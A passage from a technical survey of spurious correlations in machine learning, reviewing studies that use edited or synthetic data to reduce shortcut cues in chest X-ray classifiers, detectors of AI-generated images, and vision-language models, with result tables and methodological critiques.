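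Because the models' probabilities aren't on a common scale, the researchers converted each probability to a percentile among that model's predictions for the whole collection. They then took the median change in percentile after an edit. For example, if adding edema to a scan moves its hernia score from the 20th to the 60th percentile, the change is 40 percentile points.

In all four models, adding one finding changed the predictions for the others:

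- The TorchXRayVision model trained on four collections gave much higher scores for every finding after the addition of a mass, an effusion, an enlarged heart or edema.
- The model trained only on the NIH scans showed less of this.
- ElixrB reacted strongly for all findings. Its scores for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 points when another finding was added.
- Ark+ reacted least, but adding a mass raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points.

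Some of these increases may be correct. If the editor enlarges the heart while adding a mass, a good model should give a higher score for an enlarged heart. Increases in the hernia score are better evidence of dependence, because there is no obvious reason why adding edema or effusion would also add a hernia to the image. Percentiles can also make small changes look large. When nearly all hernia probabilities are below 1%, an increase from 0.1% to 0.5% could move a scan past half the collection without changing any diagnosis.

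The comparison also needs a control for the editing itself. Editing compresses a scan, adds noise and then removes it, which Cooke and colleagues warn could leave changes that human readers can't see. One could measure the effect by editing normal scans with the prompt for a normal scan and checking whether the disease scores rise.

### Training on edited scans

Cooke and colleagues then trained their own model on batches of 32 real and synthetic scans. According to their methods section, the synthetic scans were made by editing 10,000 normal scans that RoentGen had generated, although their introduction describes the synthetic scans as edited versions of the real ones. RoentMod edited each of the 10,000 scans twice for each of the eight findings, and 136,000 of the results went into training alongside about 65,000 real NIH scans. About two thirds of an average batch would therefore be synthetic.

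They measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. For one finding, it is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with the finding than to one without it:

AUC = P( score of a scan with the finding > score of a scan without it )

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares the TorchXRayVision model trained only on real NIH scans (first figure) with the new model (second figure). CheXpert comes from Stanford and PadChest from a hospital in Alicante, Spain.

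| Finding | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Edema | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
| Effusion | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.91 | – |
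| Mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.59 |

The new model outperformed the older model on all six findings in held-out NIH scans, by 0.03 to 0.19, and on five of the six in PadChest, by 0.01 to 0.11. The NIH comparison may understate the gain, because the older model could have been trained on some of the test scans.

But these gains may not have come from breaking the link between diseases. The largest gains on NIH scans were for edema and hernia, which appear in only 268 and 191 of the 64,628 NIH scans the researchers describe. The synthetic data added about 16,000 examples of each. More examples of a rare disease would probably help even if they contained the old correlations, just as nearly half of the gain on smiling faces in Qraitem and colleagues' experiment came from extra images alone. A fair control would use the same number of generated scans, with diseases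 occurring together as they do in real patients.

AUC is also a poor measure of the dependence itself. Ark+ raised all its scores when a mass appeared, yet it had a higher AUC than the new model on five of the six findings in PadChest. In real patients, some diseases make others more likely, so a model that uses this can rank patients well.

### A reversed cue from single-finding edits

When Cooke and colleagues repeated the stress test on the new model, most of the old dependence had disappeared. Adding a mass still raised the pneumonia score too much, and adding edema still raised the enlarged-heart score more than the readers' findings justified. For other pairs of findings, the dependence had reversed, so the model tended to under-predict one finding when the other was present.

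Suppose each patient contributes seven scans: one normal and six with a single finding each. Effusion then appears in one scan out of seven. Among the scans with a mass it never appears, and among those without a mass it appears in one out of six. A network can therefore lower its error by treating a mass as evidence against effusion. If every finding occurs in a share p of the scans and no two occur together, the correlation between any two is

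(0 − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = −p / (1 − p)

which for p = 1/7 is −1/6. The original data had a positive correlation, and the edits replace it with a negative one.

Cooke and colleagues partly anticipated this when they chose the labels. A scan edited to show edema may also show an enlarged heart, so labelling the heart as normal would often be wrong. In small trials they compared labelling the unrequested findings as absent, ignoring them, and using the rate at which the readers had seen them, and they chose the last. A scan with added edema therefore had a target of 0.92 for an enlarged heart. This avoids a negative correlation between findings that the editor often produces together. But where the readers rarely saw a second finding, its target was still close to zero.

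The reversed cue matters because a model that detects an effusion could miss a tumour in the same patient. Cooke and colleagues call the effect slight. It should do the most harm among patients with several diseases, and only 21% of the MIMIC-CXR scans have no finding, compared with 58% of the NIH scans. The stress test can't show how often the model would miss a second disease, because the edited scans were also meant to contain only one. A more direct test would compare how many real tumours the model detects in patients with and without an effusion.

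They suggest adding several findings to the same scan. With two findings, the correlation would be zero if equal numbers of scans showed neither, only the first, only the second, and both. Six findings have 64 combinations, but deciding at random whether to include each finding would also bring the correlation to zero on average, without making every combination for every patient. But the reader study covered only prompts with a single finding, so it doesn't show whether the editor can add several reliably.

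They also mention recalibration during training. Raising all of the model's tumour scores by the same amount wouldn't be enough, because the difference between patients with and without an effusion would remain.

### Changing the X-ray view instead of the disease

The reversed cue arose because the cue was itself one of the diseases the model had to predict. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) edited the direction from which the machine takes the picture, a cue that is not a diagnosis. Hospitals usually take a PA view (from back to front) of patients who can stand and an AP view (from front to back) of patients lying down.

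Xing and colleagues' generator, RadCF, turns random noise into a scan, given the view, the patient's sex and age, and whether there is an effusion. To edit a scan, it converts the scan to noise using the true attributes, changes one attribute, and converts the same noise back into a scan. They first trained it on CheXpert and then adapted it to NIH scans. With 5% of the NIH data, 99% of its view changes succeeded, compared with 68% for a generator trained on that 5% alone.

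The researchers created a spurious correlation between effusion and the PA view through their selection of NIH scans. At the strongest setting, 81% of the PA scans and 0.6% of the AP scans showed an effusion. They then trained classifiers to detect effusion, changed the view in the test scans, and measured how often the classifiers' answers changed. This flip rate rose from 11% at the weakest of ten settings to 47% at the strongest. Ordinary changes such as mirroring and small shifts had no such effect.

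To remove the dependence, they added a copy of every training scan with the view switched and the label unchanged. At the strongest setting, the original training set had 695 scans with an effusion and 5,209 without. Adding the copies gave each view those same numbers, so the view no longer predicted the label. The table compares this remedy with two others in a separate experiment, where all three used training sets of the same size. Flip rates are in per cent.

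| Training data | Flip rate, weakest link | Flip rate, medium link | Flip rate, strongest link | AUC on real scans, strongest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scans | 7.0 | 25.3 | 59.3 | 0.703 |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 21.4 | 30.7 | 46.8 | 0.734 |
| Random crops, rotations and colour changes | 8.8 | 26.3 | 65.5 | 0.714 |
| Scans with the view switched | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 0.712 |

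Duplicating scans did little at the strongest setting, where only 31 AP scans showed an effusion. Switching the view kept the flip rate close to its level at the weakest setting.

Xing and colleagues used one version of RadCF to make the training scans and another to test the classifier. This guards against a classifier doing well only because it has adapted to one generator's edits. Plumb and colleagues tested with a different kind of edit for the same reason. But two versions of RadCF may still leave similar traces in the scans. Cooke and colleagues used RoentMod for both training and testing.

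The AUC on real scans is less encouraging. It rose only from 0.703 to 0.712, although the same method reached 0.852 at the weakest setting. The test scans can't have had the full planted correlation, because the view alone would then have given an AUC of about 0.96. A classifier that had stopped using the view should therefore have scored higher than before.

One possible explanation is that the edits damaged the signs of effusion. In a separate test, another classifier found the original effusion status in only 73% of the scans whose view RadCF had changed, though some of those errors may be the classifier's own. Another possible explanation is that the network followed the view in real scans and did the opposite in edited ones, as can happen when training mixes photographs and generated images. It would then give the same answer for a real scan and its edited copy, so the flip rate would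 be zero even though every answer depended on the view. Comparing two edited copies, one for each view, would reveal this.

### Balancing sex, age and race

Networks can also infer a patient's sex, age and self-reported race from an X-ray, often better than radiologists. If a disease is more common in one group in the training data, a network can use these attributes as cues for it. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues tried to counter this with RoentGen-v2, an image generator that takes a patient's age, race and sex along with the text of a radiology report. They requested eight scans for each report in their MIMIC-CXR training set, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, so neither sex nor race or ethnicity predicted the disease in the requests.

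Separate networks checked whether each generated scan matched the requested sex, race and age. The researchers discarded 9.4% of the requests after repeated failures, nearly all because the scans did not match the requested race. The final 565,154 scans are not fully balanced by race, with about 156,000 each for White, Black and Hispanic patients but 98,000 for Asian patients.

They compared four ways of training a disease classifier: on 66,000 real scans, on synthetic scans only, on both together, and on synthetic scans and then real ones. The table gives the AUC averaged over diseases. All the real training scans came from MIMIC-CXR, while the VinDr scans come from Hanoi.

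| Test data | Real only | Synthetic only | Mixed | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Training in two stages gave the highest AUC in every case, which agrees with Qraitem and colleagues' results on photographs. It raised AUC by an average of 6.5% over training on real scans alone, while mixing real and synthetic scans raised it by 2.7%. After training on synthetic scans, a classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real scans to match one trained on all 66,000.

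Moroianu and colleagues assessed fairness by comparing underdiagnosis rates, the share of sick patients whom the classifier labels healthy, across demographic groups. Two-stage training reduced the gap between the highest and lowest group rates by 19.3% on average. For groups defined by sex and age, the gap fell from 0.614 to 0.519 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.603 to 0.490 on PadChest, so large differences remained. The gap in these groups was smallest after training on synthetic scans alone. The second stage uses real scans in which disease and demographics are still linked, so it may have restored some of the classifier's dependence on demographics.

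These results don't isolate the effect of balancing, because there was no comparison with a generated set of the same size that kept the original mix of patients. A gap in error rates also doesn't measure how much a model depends on age or sex, since older patients may have diseases that are harder to recognise. RadCF can change a patient's apparent age or sex in a scan, so it could supply the counterfactual pairs needed to test this dependence directly.

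Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, report similar improvements with about 84,000 scans generated by a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. As they raised the synthetic share of the training data from 0 to 100%, the AUC gap between men and women fell from 0.030 to 0.003, and the gap between racial groups fell from 0.062 to 0.010. Adding synthetic data also raised one model's AUC on CheXpert from 0.818 to 0.841. All the diseases were equally common in the synthetic scans, but only about a tenth of the scans had demographic labels, so balancing the diseases may have mattered more than balancing demographic groups. The classifiers trained on both real and synthetic scans were tested on other scans from the same real collections, so their results don't show how they would perform at a new hospital.

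### Fairness at a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, give a reason not to assume such gains will carry over. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR using six training methods, none of which used synthetic data. Some methods reweighted the groups, and others removed demographic information from the features, much like task scrubbing in robots.

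Yang and colleagues first measured how well a simple classifier could recover a patient's demographic group from a model's features. Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. For age and the "no finding" label, the correlation was 0.82. This doesn't prove that the models used the information, as the researchers point out, but it makes that more likely. On further MIMIC-CXR scans, several methods closed the gaps with little loss of AUC.

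They then tested the models on five other collections. A model's AUC on MIMIC-CXR was a good predictor of its AUC on the other collections, but its fairness on MIMIC-CXR did not reliably predict its fairness on them. For effusion and age, the fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR and on the other collections had a correlation of 0.98, while for collapsed lungs and sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50. Of 16 disease-attribute pairs, five had a negative correlation and three more had only a weak positive one.

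A model with similar error rates across groups at one hospital can have unequal rates at another. One model trained on CheXpert misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

With RoentGen-v2, underdiagnosis gaps shrank on all three outside collections where Moroianu and colleagues measured them. But on PadChest, the gap in AUC between groups defined by sex and age grew by 6.8%, even though the underdiagnosis gap between the same groups shrank by 18.7%.

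Removing the dependence isn't always right, either. Sex affects breast cancer risk, for example, and Yang and colleagues argue that a model should use it to the extent that it affects the disease. In their experiments, models with more equal error rates tended to have larger differences between groups in how well the predicted probabilities matched the true rates.

When only data from the first hospital were available, choosing the model whose features encoded the least information about a patient's demographic group led to smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the first hospital. Developers could apply the same check to classifiers trained on synthetic scans, since it requires no scans from the new hospital, only demographic labels.

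## Detectors of AI-generated images that learned file format and content

In the experiments with photographs and X-rays, traces of the image generator were a problem because a classifier could use them to tell generated images from real ones. A detector of AI-generated images needs those traces to label a picture "real" or "fake". But the traces are faint, and the detector can usually label its training images correctly using easier cues. Developers collect the real pictures from the web and make the fakes with a generator, so the two also differ in compression, size and subject matter.

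### Compression and size as cues

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) compared six common training collections in *Fake or JPEG?* In all six, most of the photographs had gone through JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space. The generated images were PNG files, which preserve every pixel. JPEG compression leaves marks in the pixels, which are the detector's only input, so the detector can distinguish the two formats.

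Researchers trained ResNet-50 detectors on GenImage, which pairs ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators. When the fakes in the test set were compressed, the detectors classified many of them as real. The detector trained on BigGAN images classified every fake as real, even with mild compression at JPEG quality 95. The detectors may have learned to associate compression with real photographs, or compression may have erased the traces left by the generators.

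To separate the two explanations, Grommelt and colleagues compressed uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no generator traces to erase. The detector trained on Midjourney images classified 80.5% of the photographs as real before compression, 94.8% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Only the compression had changed, so the detector was responding to it.

Image size was also a cue. The detectors shrink every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves traces that vary with the amount of shrinking. A typical ImageNet photograph, at about 450 pixels a side, shrinks more than a 256-pixel fake. Even after the researchers equalised the compression, detectors did worse on photographs about as large as the fakes they had trained on.

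Grommelt and colleagues then trained detectors only on photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and a size close to 512 pixels, and on 512-pixel fakes that they compressed to the same quality. Average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, although the training set had shrunk from about 320,000 images to 75,000. But accuracy fell by about 7 points when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on Wukong, another 512-pixel generator, evidently because some of the earlier success had come from the shared size.

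Randomly compressing training images is a common precaution, but it doesn't fully remove the format cue, because the photographs end up compressed twice and the fakes only once. This leaves different traces in the two sets.

Neither fix deals with subject matter, a problem Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) show in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*. They tested existing detectors on fakes, all from DALL-E 3, made to match photographs from either of two collections. A detector would label most of the fakes matched to one collection as fake and most of those matched to the other as real.

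### Making a fake from each photograph

Their remedy, B-Free, makes every fake image from a real photograph. It uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, which includes an autoencoder. The encoder compresses the photograph into a small grid of numbers, the model adds noise to the grid and removes it in steps, and the decoder turns the grid back into a picture.

Guillaro and colleagues use the inpainting version of the model, which repaints part of a picture. It takes a picture, a mask marking the area to repaint, and a text description. When the mask is empty, the model regenerates the whole picture with the same scene and size, and they call the result a self-conditioned fake. An earlier approach generated a new picture from the photograph's caption, so the new picture matched the subject only loosely. Another ran the photograph through the autoencoder alone, without the noise steps.

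The photographs came from COCO. Each of the 51,517 originals has six fakes:

- the self-conditioned copy;
- a copy in which the model has replaced one object with another of the same category;
- a copy in which it has replaced the object with one from a different but related category;
- a second version of each of these three, with the original pixels restored everywhere except in the object.

In the restored versions, most of the picture is a real photograph, but the label is "fake". A detector has to find the generated part to classify them correctly, because they also contain signs of a real photograph.

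It is less clear that the pairs share a format, because COCO photographs are JPEGs and the decoder produces new pixels. Guillaro and colleagues rely on random blurring and compression in training, which Grommelt and colleagues consider an incomplete precaution. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, say that B-Free overlooks format for this reason. But B-Free's accuracy was between 95.6% and 99.8% for the five generators reported on Synthbuster, where neither the photographs nor the fakes have been compressed. A detector that treated missing JPEG marks as a sign of a fake would call those photographs fake too, and its accuracy would drop towards 50%.

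### What the inpainted variants add

Guillaro and colleagues trained the same network on different kinds of fakes. The table shows AUC and balanced accuracy averaged over ten test sets, and balanced accuracy on three of those sets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on real images and the accuracy on fake images, so guessing gives 50%.

| Fakes in training | AUC, average | Accuracy, average | DALL-E 2 | FLUX | Reddit |
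|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from captions | 0.935 | 61.9 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 67.2 |
| Autoencoder copies | 0.946 | 80.7 | 52.2 | 64.0 | 75.5 |
| Autoencoder copies and inpainted variants | 0.955 | 83.9 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 76.1 |
| Self-conditioned copies | 0.947 | 81.4 | 58.1 | 59.4 | 66.3 |
| … and objects of the same category | 0.980 | 92.2 | 77.8 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| … and objects of other categories | 0.990 | 95.2 | 95.9 | 85.3 | 89.8 |
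| … and scaling, noise, cut-outs and colour changes | 0.993 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 86.3 |

Replacing caption-based fakes with copies raised accuracy by about 19 points but AUC by only 0.01. The detector trained on caption-based fakes already ranked most fakes above most photographs, but its scores fell on the wrong side of the fixed 0.5 threshold. One could adjust the threshold using a few examples from each new generator, but nobody knows which generator made a suspicious picture, so accuracy at a fixed threshold is the more useful measure.

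The noise steps helped little by themselves. Self-conditioned copies were less than a point better than autoencoder copies on average, and worse on all three social networks tested. With the inpainted variants, their advantage was about 8 points. Guillaro and colleagues attribute this to the noise steps leaving traces in the picture's coarser structure as well as its fine detail. Replacing inpainting with two standard ways of blending training images lowered the average to 78.6%.

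Fine-tuning every layer of DINOv2, an image network that Meta trained without labels, gave 95.2%, while retraining only its last layer gave 68.5%. On Waterbirds, retraining only the last layer was enough to remove most of the background dependence. It did worse here probably because the last layer's features describe what a picture shows, while the generator's traces are in details that earlier layers pick up.

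### Unseen generators, social networks and reposted images

The finished detector, B-Free, was compared with fifteen others. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent for B-Free and four of them. SynthWildX contains images from X. The "uploaded" column gives results on the FakeInversion test after the images were mildly shrunk and JPEG-compressed to imitate posting on a social network.

| Detector | Ten test sets | GenImage, fakes compressed | SynthWildX | FakeInversion | FakeInversion, uploaded |
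|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 96.3 | 89.3 | 95.6 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| DMID | 75.6 | 79.0 | 76.6 | 96.1 | 81.3 |
| CoDE | 67.3 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 78.8 | 74.4 |
| UnivFD | 62.4 | 65.5 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 50.0 |
| NPR | 42.7 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 87.0 | 49.9 |

NPR's accuracy fell from 87% to chance after changes that a person would barely notice. It may have relied on the file's history or on real traces of AI generation that don't survive compression, and this test can't distinguish the two. B-Free's accuracy didn't change, and it stayed above 80% under every level of compression, resizing and blurring that Guillaro and colleagues applied to the Synthbuster dataset.

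The B-Free paper also tests detectors on 1,400 collected copies of real and fake pictures that had gone viral. Each repost degrades a picture slightly, and within a day of the first post most other detectors scored below 70%. B-Free stayed at around 92% for copies posted many days later.

The comparison somewhat overstates B-Free's advantage, because eight of the fifteen other detectors had trained on ProGAN, a much older generator. Retraining one of them, RINE, shows more clearly how much the training data contribute. Its accuracy was 65.0% when trained on ProGAN images, 75.7% on images from a diffusion model, and 83.2% on the B-Free set, so more than half of the gain came with the switch to a newer type of generator. In another check, B-Free's own network reached 87.5% when trained on about 8 million caption-based fakes from four generators, compared with 95.2% when trained on the 309,000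 paired fakes.

### Frequency differences between matching pictures

A photograph and an autoencoder's copy of it can look identical and still differ systematically. Chen and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to break images down into wave patterns, from coarse to fine. The fine patterns were much stronger in the copies than in the photographs, probably because JPEG compression had weakened them in the photographs and the autoencoder's decoder restored them. A detector trained on these images then learns to treat strong fine patterns as a sign of a fake, and this cue fails once someone compresses the fake.

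SAFE, an existing detector that uses image frequencies, recognised 93% of such copies as AI-generated. When Chen and colleagues replaced the finest detail in the copies with that of the original photographs, it recognised about 0.5%. SAFE therefore relied on fine detail, but some of that detail may have been real traces of the decoder rather than spurious cues.

Their method, dual data alignment, applies this replacement to the training fakes and then blends in some of the original photograph:

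fake = r × photograph + (1 − r) × corrected copy

where r is a random share, drawn anew for each image up to a fixed maximum. With r = 0.3, for example, every pixel is 30% original.

Compared with training on plain autoencoder copies, the method raised balanced accuracy from 86.2% to 95.5% on GenImage, from 85.2% to 94.6% on Synthbuster, and from 62.8% to 74.3% on Chameleon, a difficult collection of web images. Both changes to the fakes contribute to these gains. Blending makes the remaining traces fainter, which could help by making the training task harder, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing the frequency cue.

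On WildRF, which contains pictures from Facebook, Reddit and X, the method reached 95.1% compared with about 93% for B-Free, and the whole lead came from the Reddit pictures.

### Cues that nobody has identified

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* that detectors still find unknown cues after researchers have dealt with format, content and frequency. They infer this from the training loss, which falls to about 0.2 within roughly 100 steps. They consider that too fast for a network learning subtle traces. Adding a little random noise to the network's internal features slowed the fall and improved accuracy on unseen generators. Their method, PiND, learns what noise to add, and they report gains of up to 8 points over earlier detectors.

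A fast fall in the loss is weak evidence for the claim, though the claim may well be true. The fall shows that something in the training data easily separates real images from fake ones. That could be an unknown cue or the traces of one particular generator, which a large pretrained network may learn quickly. Noise can also improve a detector without removing any spurious dependence. Finding an unknown cue would take a test like the one Grommelt and colleagues ran, in which changing one property of a real photograph changed the detector's verdict.

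### A second source of traces

Paired training can also tie a detector to the traces left by the model that made the copies. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this artifact bias in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*. They made a second set of fakes by shrinking each photograph to a quarter of its width and height and enlarging it again with SRGAN. SRGAN is a GAN, an older type of generator trained to fool a second network. The detector trained on autoencoder copies did better on images from diffusion models, while the one trained on SRGAN copies did better on images from GANs.

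Training one detector on both sets gave a disappointing compromise. Li, Yang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting updates. When the two sets push the weights in opposing directions, a step in the second set's direction raises the error on the first. The researchers measured the agreement between the directions in 50 batches, on a scale from −1 to 1. It averaged 0.015 and was negative in 14 batches. The directions were therefore unrelated on average rather than opposed, so conflicting updates don't explain much of the loss in performance.

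Their solution is to train a separate detector on each set, freeze both, and train a small network to combine the detectors' internal features. The table compares the balanced accuracy of this method with that of dual data alignment on the same pretrained networks.

| Method | Pretrained network | GAN images | Diffusion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual data alignment | DINOv2 | 72.5 | 90.0 |
| Two sources combined | DINOv2 | 89.8 | 92.2 |
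| Dual data alignment | DINOv3 | 89.2 | 92.5 |
| Two sources combined | DINOv3 | 94.1 | 95.1 |

With DINOv2, the extra source nearly closed the gap between the two families. Replacing DINOv2 with its successor narrowed it almost as much, without any new fakes. As with the robot policies that relied on the camera view, the dependence came from the pretrained network as well as from the data.

Li, Yang and colleagues also measured 90.3% for dual data alignment on WildRF, almost five points below the figure from Chen and colleagues, who used B-Free's test settings. Dual data alignment's two-point lead over B-Free on WildRF is smaller than the difference between these two measurements.

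### Ignoring evidence that a picture is real

In *Stay-Positive*, Rajan and Lee (2025) keep the training images unchanged and restrict what the detector may use. They started from another format cue, WEBP compression, which is common on the web. Some of the photographs used to train two existing detectors had been compressed this way, so the detectors treated WEBP marks as a sign of a real photograph.

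The last layer of such a detector adds up its features, none of which can be negative:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A high score means "fake", so a feature with a positive weight counts as evidence for a fake, and one with a negative weight as evidence for a real photograph. Suppose a WEBP-compressed fake has generator traces of strength 2 with weight 1, and WEBP marks of strength 3 with weight −1. With b = 0 the score is −1, so the detector classifies the image as real. Rajan and Lee retrain the last layer and set any weight that becomes negative to zero. The WEBP marks then no longer lower the score, which rises to 2.

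This made both detectors much more robust to WEBP compression without anyone having to identify the cue in advance. It also helped them detect images from newer generators. Older autoencoders garbled small text, so detectors could treat fine detail as evidence of a real photograph, but FLUX can reproduce that detail. Average precision, which measures how well the scores rank fakes above photographs, rose from 57.3% to 99.3% on FLUX images for one detector and from 80.6% to 90.5% for the other. On photographs with about half of the pixels repainted, it rose from 6.1% to 97.5% for the first detector. B-Free's restored backgrounds similarly make signs of a real photograph useless as evidence.

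The restriction works in only one direction. Enlarging a real photograph still makes the detector more likely to call it fake, because the detector uses marks of enlargement as evidence that an image is fake. The earlier layers can also bypass the restriction by producing a feature that is active when WEBP marks are absent. Detectors did worse on real images when Rajan and Lee imposed the restriction on the whole network from the start, and they suspect that this bypass is the reason.

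*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) uses a model trained only on real images, taken from a lossless compression program, and flags images that fit the model poorly. Because the training includes no generated images, the detector can't learn a difference in format between real and generated ones.

### Is a generator's trace a core feature?

The traces of Stable Diffusion's decoder are a core feature for detecting images made with that decoder. They are also a cue for detecting AI-generated images in general, but only as long as generators have similar decoders. Rajan and Lee take on only the narrower task of detecting images from a known family of generators.

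So far the traces have carried over fairly well to other generators. B-Free had 92.3% accuracy on FLUX and 94.2% on two autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece. Guillaro and colleagues think it worked on the autoregressive generators because they compress pictures much as Stable Diffusion does. The traces help less when a generator's last step differs more from Stable Diffusion's. B-Free's accuracy on BigGAN was 68.7%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a detector trained only on plain autoencoder copies scored 99.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 50.6% on BigGAN and 52.4% on ADM, a diffusion model without an autoencoder's decoder.

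Detection rates can also differ between decoders in the same family. In tests by Li, Yang and colleagues, a DINOv2 detector trained with dual data alignment detected 99.7% of copies made by Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder but 50.2% of those made by FLUX's.

The traces could also make the detector label real photographs as fake. It learns to classify self-conditioned fakes as fake even though they are faithful copies of real photographs. If a website compressed its photographs with a similar autoencoder, they would carry the same traces, and the detector would presumably classify them as fake too.

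Guillaro and colleagues expect their detector to fail on a future generator that works in a completely different way. Developers could then pass the same photographs through the new generator and retrain the detector, if they have access to the generator and it can reproduce an existing picture.

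## Vision-language models trained on images with misleading objects

The developer of a generated-image detector knows what it should respond to, but a vision-language model answers written questions about pictures of any kind, so nobody can list in advance all the cues that might mislead it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether training such a model to resist some misleading cues also helps it resist cues that weren't in its training data.

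### From 11,225 errors to 124 cues

GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing test collections and got 11,225 wrong. It was then asked which features of each picture could have misled it. This left 1,717 errors that might come from a spurious correlation, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. A typical case is a person holding an umbrella in sunshine, which can lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy.

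For each of the 194 questions, GPT-4o wrote two short scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the misleading object and one without. Stable Diffusion made ten images from each description, and people checked them. All 3,880 images cost about $310. Yang and colleagues kept a question if the object lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 percentage points. SpuriVerse consists of the 124 questions that passed, each with its original photograph and the ten generated images that contain the object.

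A 30-point drop is only three images out of ten. If an object had no effect and a model were right on half the images at random, the model would still show such a drop 13% of the time, and at least one of three such models would show it about 35% of the time. That is close to a worst case, and 64% of the questions passed, so most of the 124 effects are probably real, though some are likely due to chance.

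The cues also vary. In 37% of cases, the model focuses on the most conspicuous thing in the picture, such as a jumping figure in the centre when the question is about someone sitting in the corner. In 33%, it infers something that usually accompanies an object in the picture, such as skiing from ski poles. A few cases, such as taking a mannequin for a person, are closer to misidentification than to spurious correlation.

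### Scores below guessing

All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below random guessing (40.7%) on the original photographs. The table shows the accuracy of seven of them in per cent. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same four collections.

| Model | Original photographs | Generated images with the object | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0 | 41.6 | 77.9 |
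| o4-mini | 33.9 | 50.5 | 83.7 |
| o3 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 85.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7 | 41.2 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 25.3 | 29.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 47.2 | 82.2 |

The low scores are partly a product of the design. GPT-4o had already failed all of these questions, so it was bound to do badly again. It came last on the photographs but third of the 15 on the generated images. The design explains the other models' scores less easily, since a model that just found the questions difficult would score near 40%. Claude's 25.7% means that it favoured particular wrong answers, often presumably the same ones that GPT-4o had chosen.

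Yang and colleagues attribute the gap in scores between misleading and ordinary questions to the misleading object, but the ordinary questions are different and were not selected for being hard. The generated images without the object would be a much better comparison. Yang and colleagues used those images to select the questions but did not report how the 15 models scored on the images.

Small differences between models' scores mean little with only 124 photographs. Llama-3.2-11B scored 37.9% in the preprint of *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) and 25.3% in the published version.

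### Warning the model

Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy on the photographs only for GPT-4o, from 16.1% to 25.0%. Qwen stayed at 37.9%, and Llama got slightly worse. A more specific prompt warned that the image might contain spurious features and asked the model to describe them, then answer without using them. This raised accuracy to 41.9% for GPT-4o, 50.0% for Llama and 51.6% for Qwen.

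Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting is unlikely to solve the problem, because even the best result is only 11 points above guessing. But the warning barely changed accuracy on ordinary questions, which fell by two points for GPT-4o, stayed about the same for Llama and rose by two points for Qwen.

### Training on some cues and testing on others

For the fine-tuning experiment, Yang and colleagues split the 124 cues into three non-overlapping sets, with about 87 for training, 25 for testing, and the rest for choosing the best version of the model. They repeated this with five different splits. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on the test cues and on ordinary questions.

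| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, photographs | Qwen, ordinary | Llama, photographs | Llama, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Original photographs | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Generated images with the object | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

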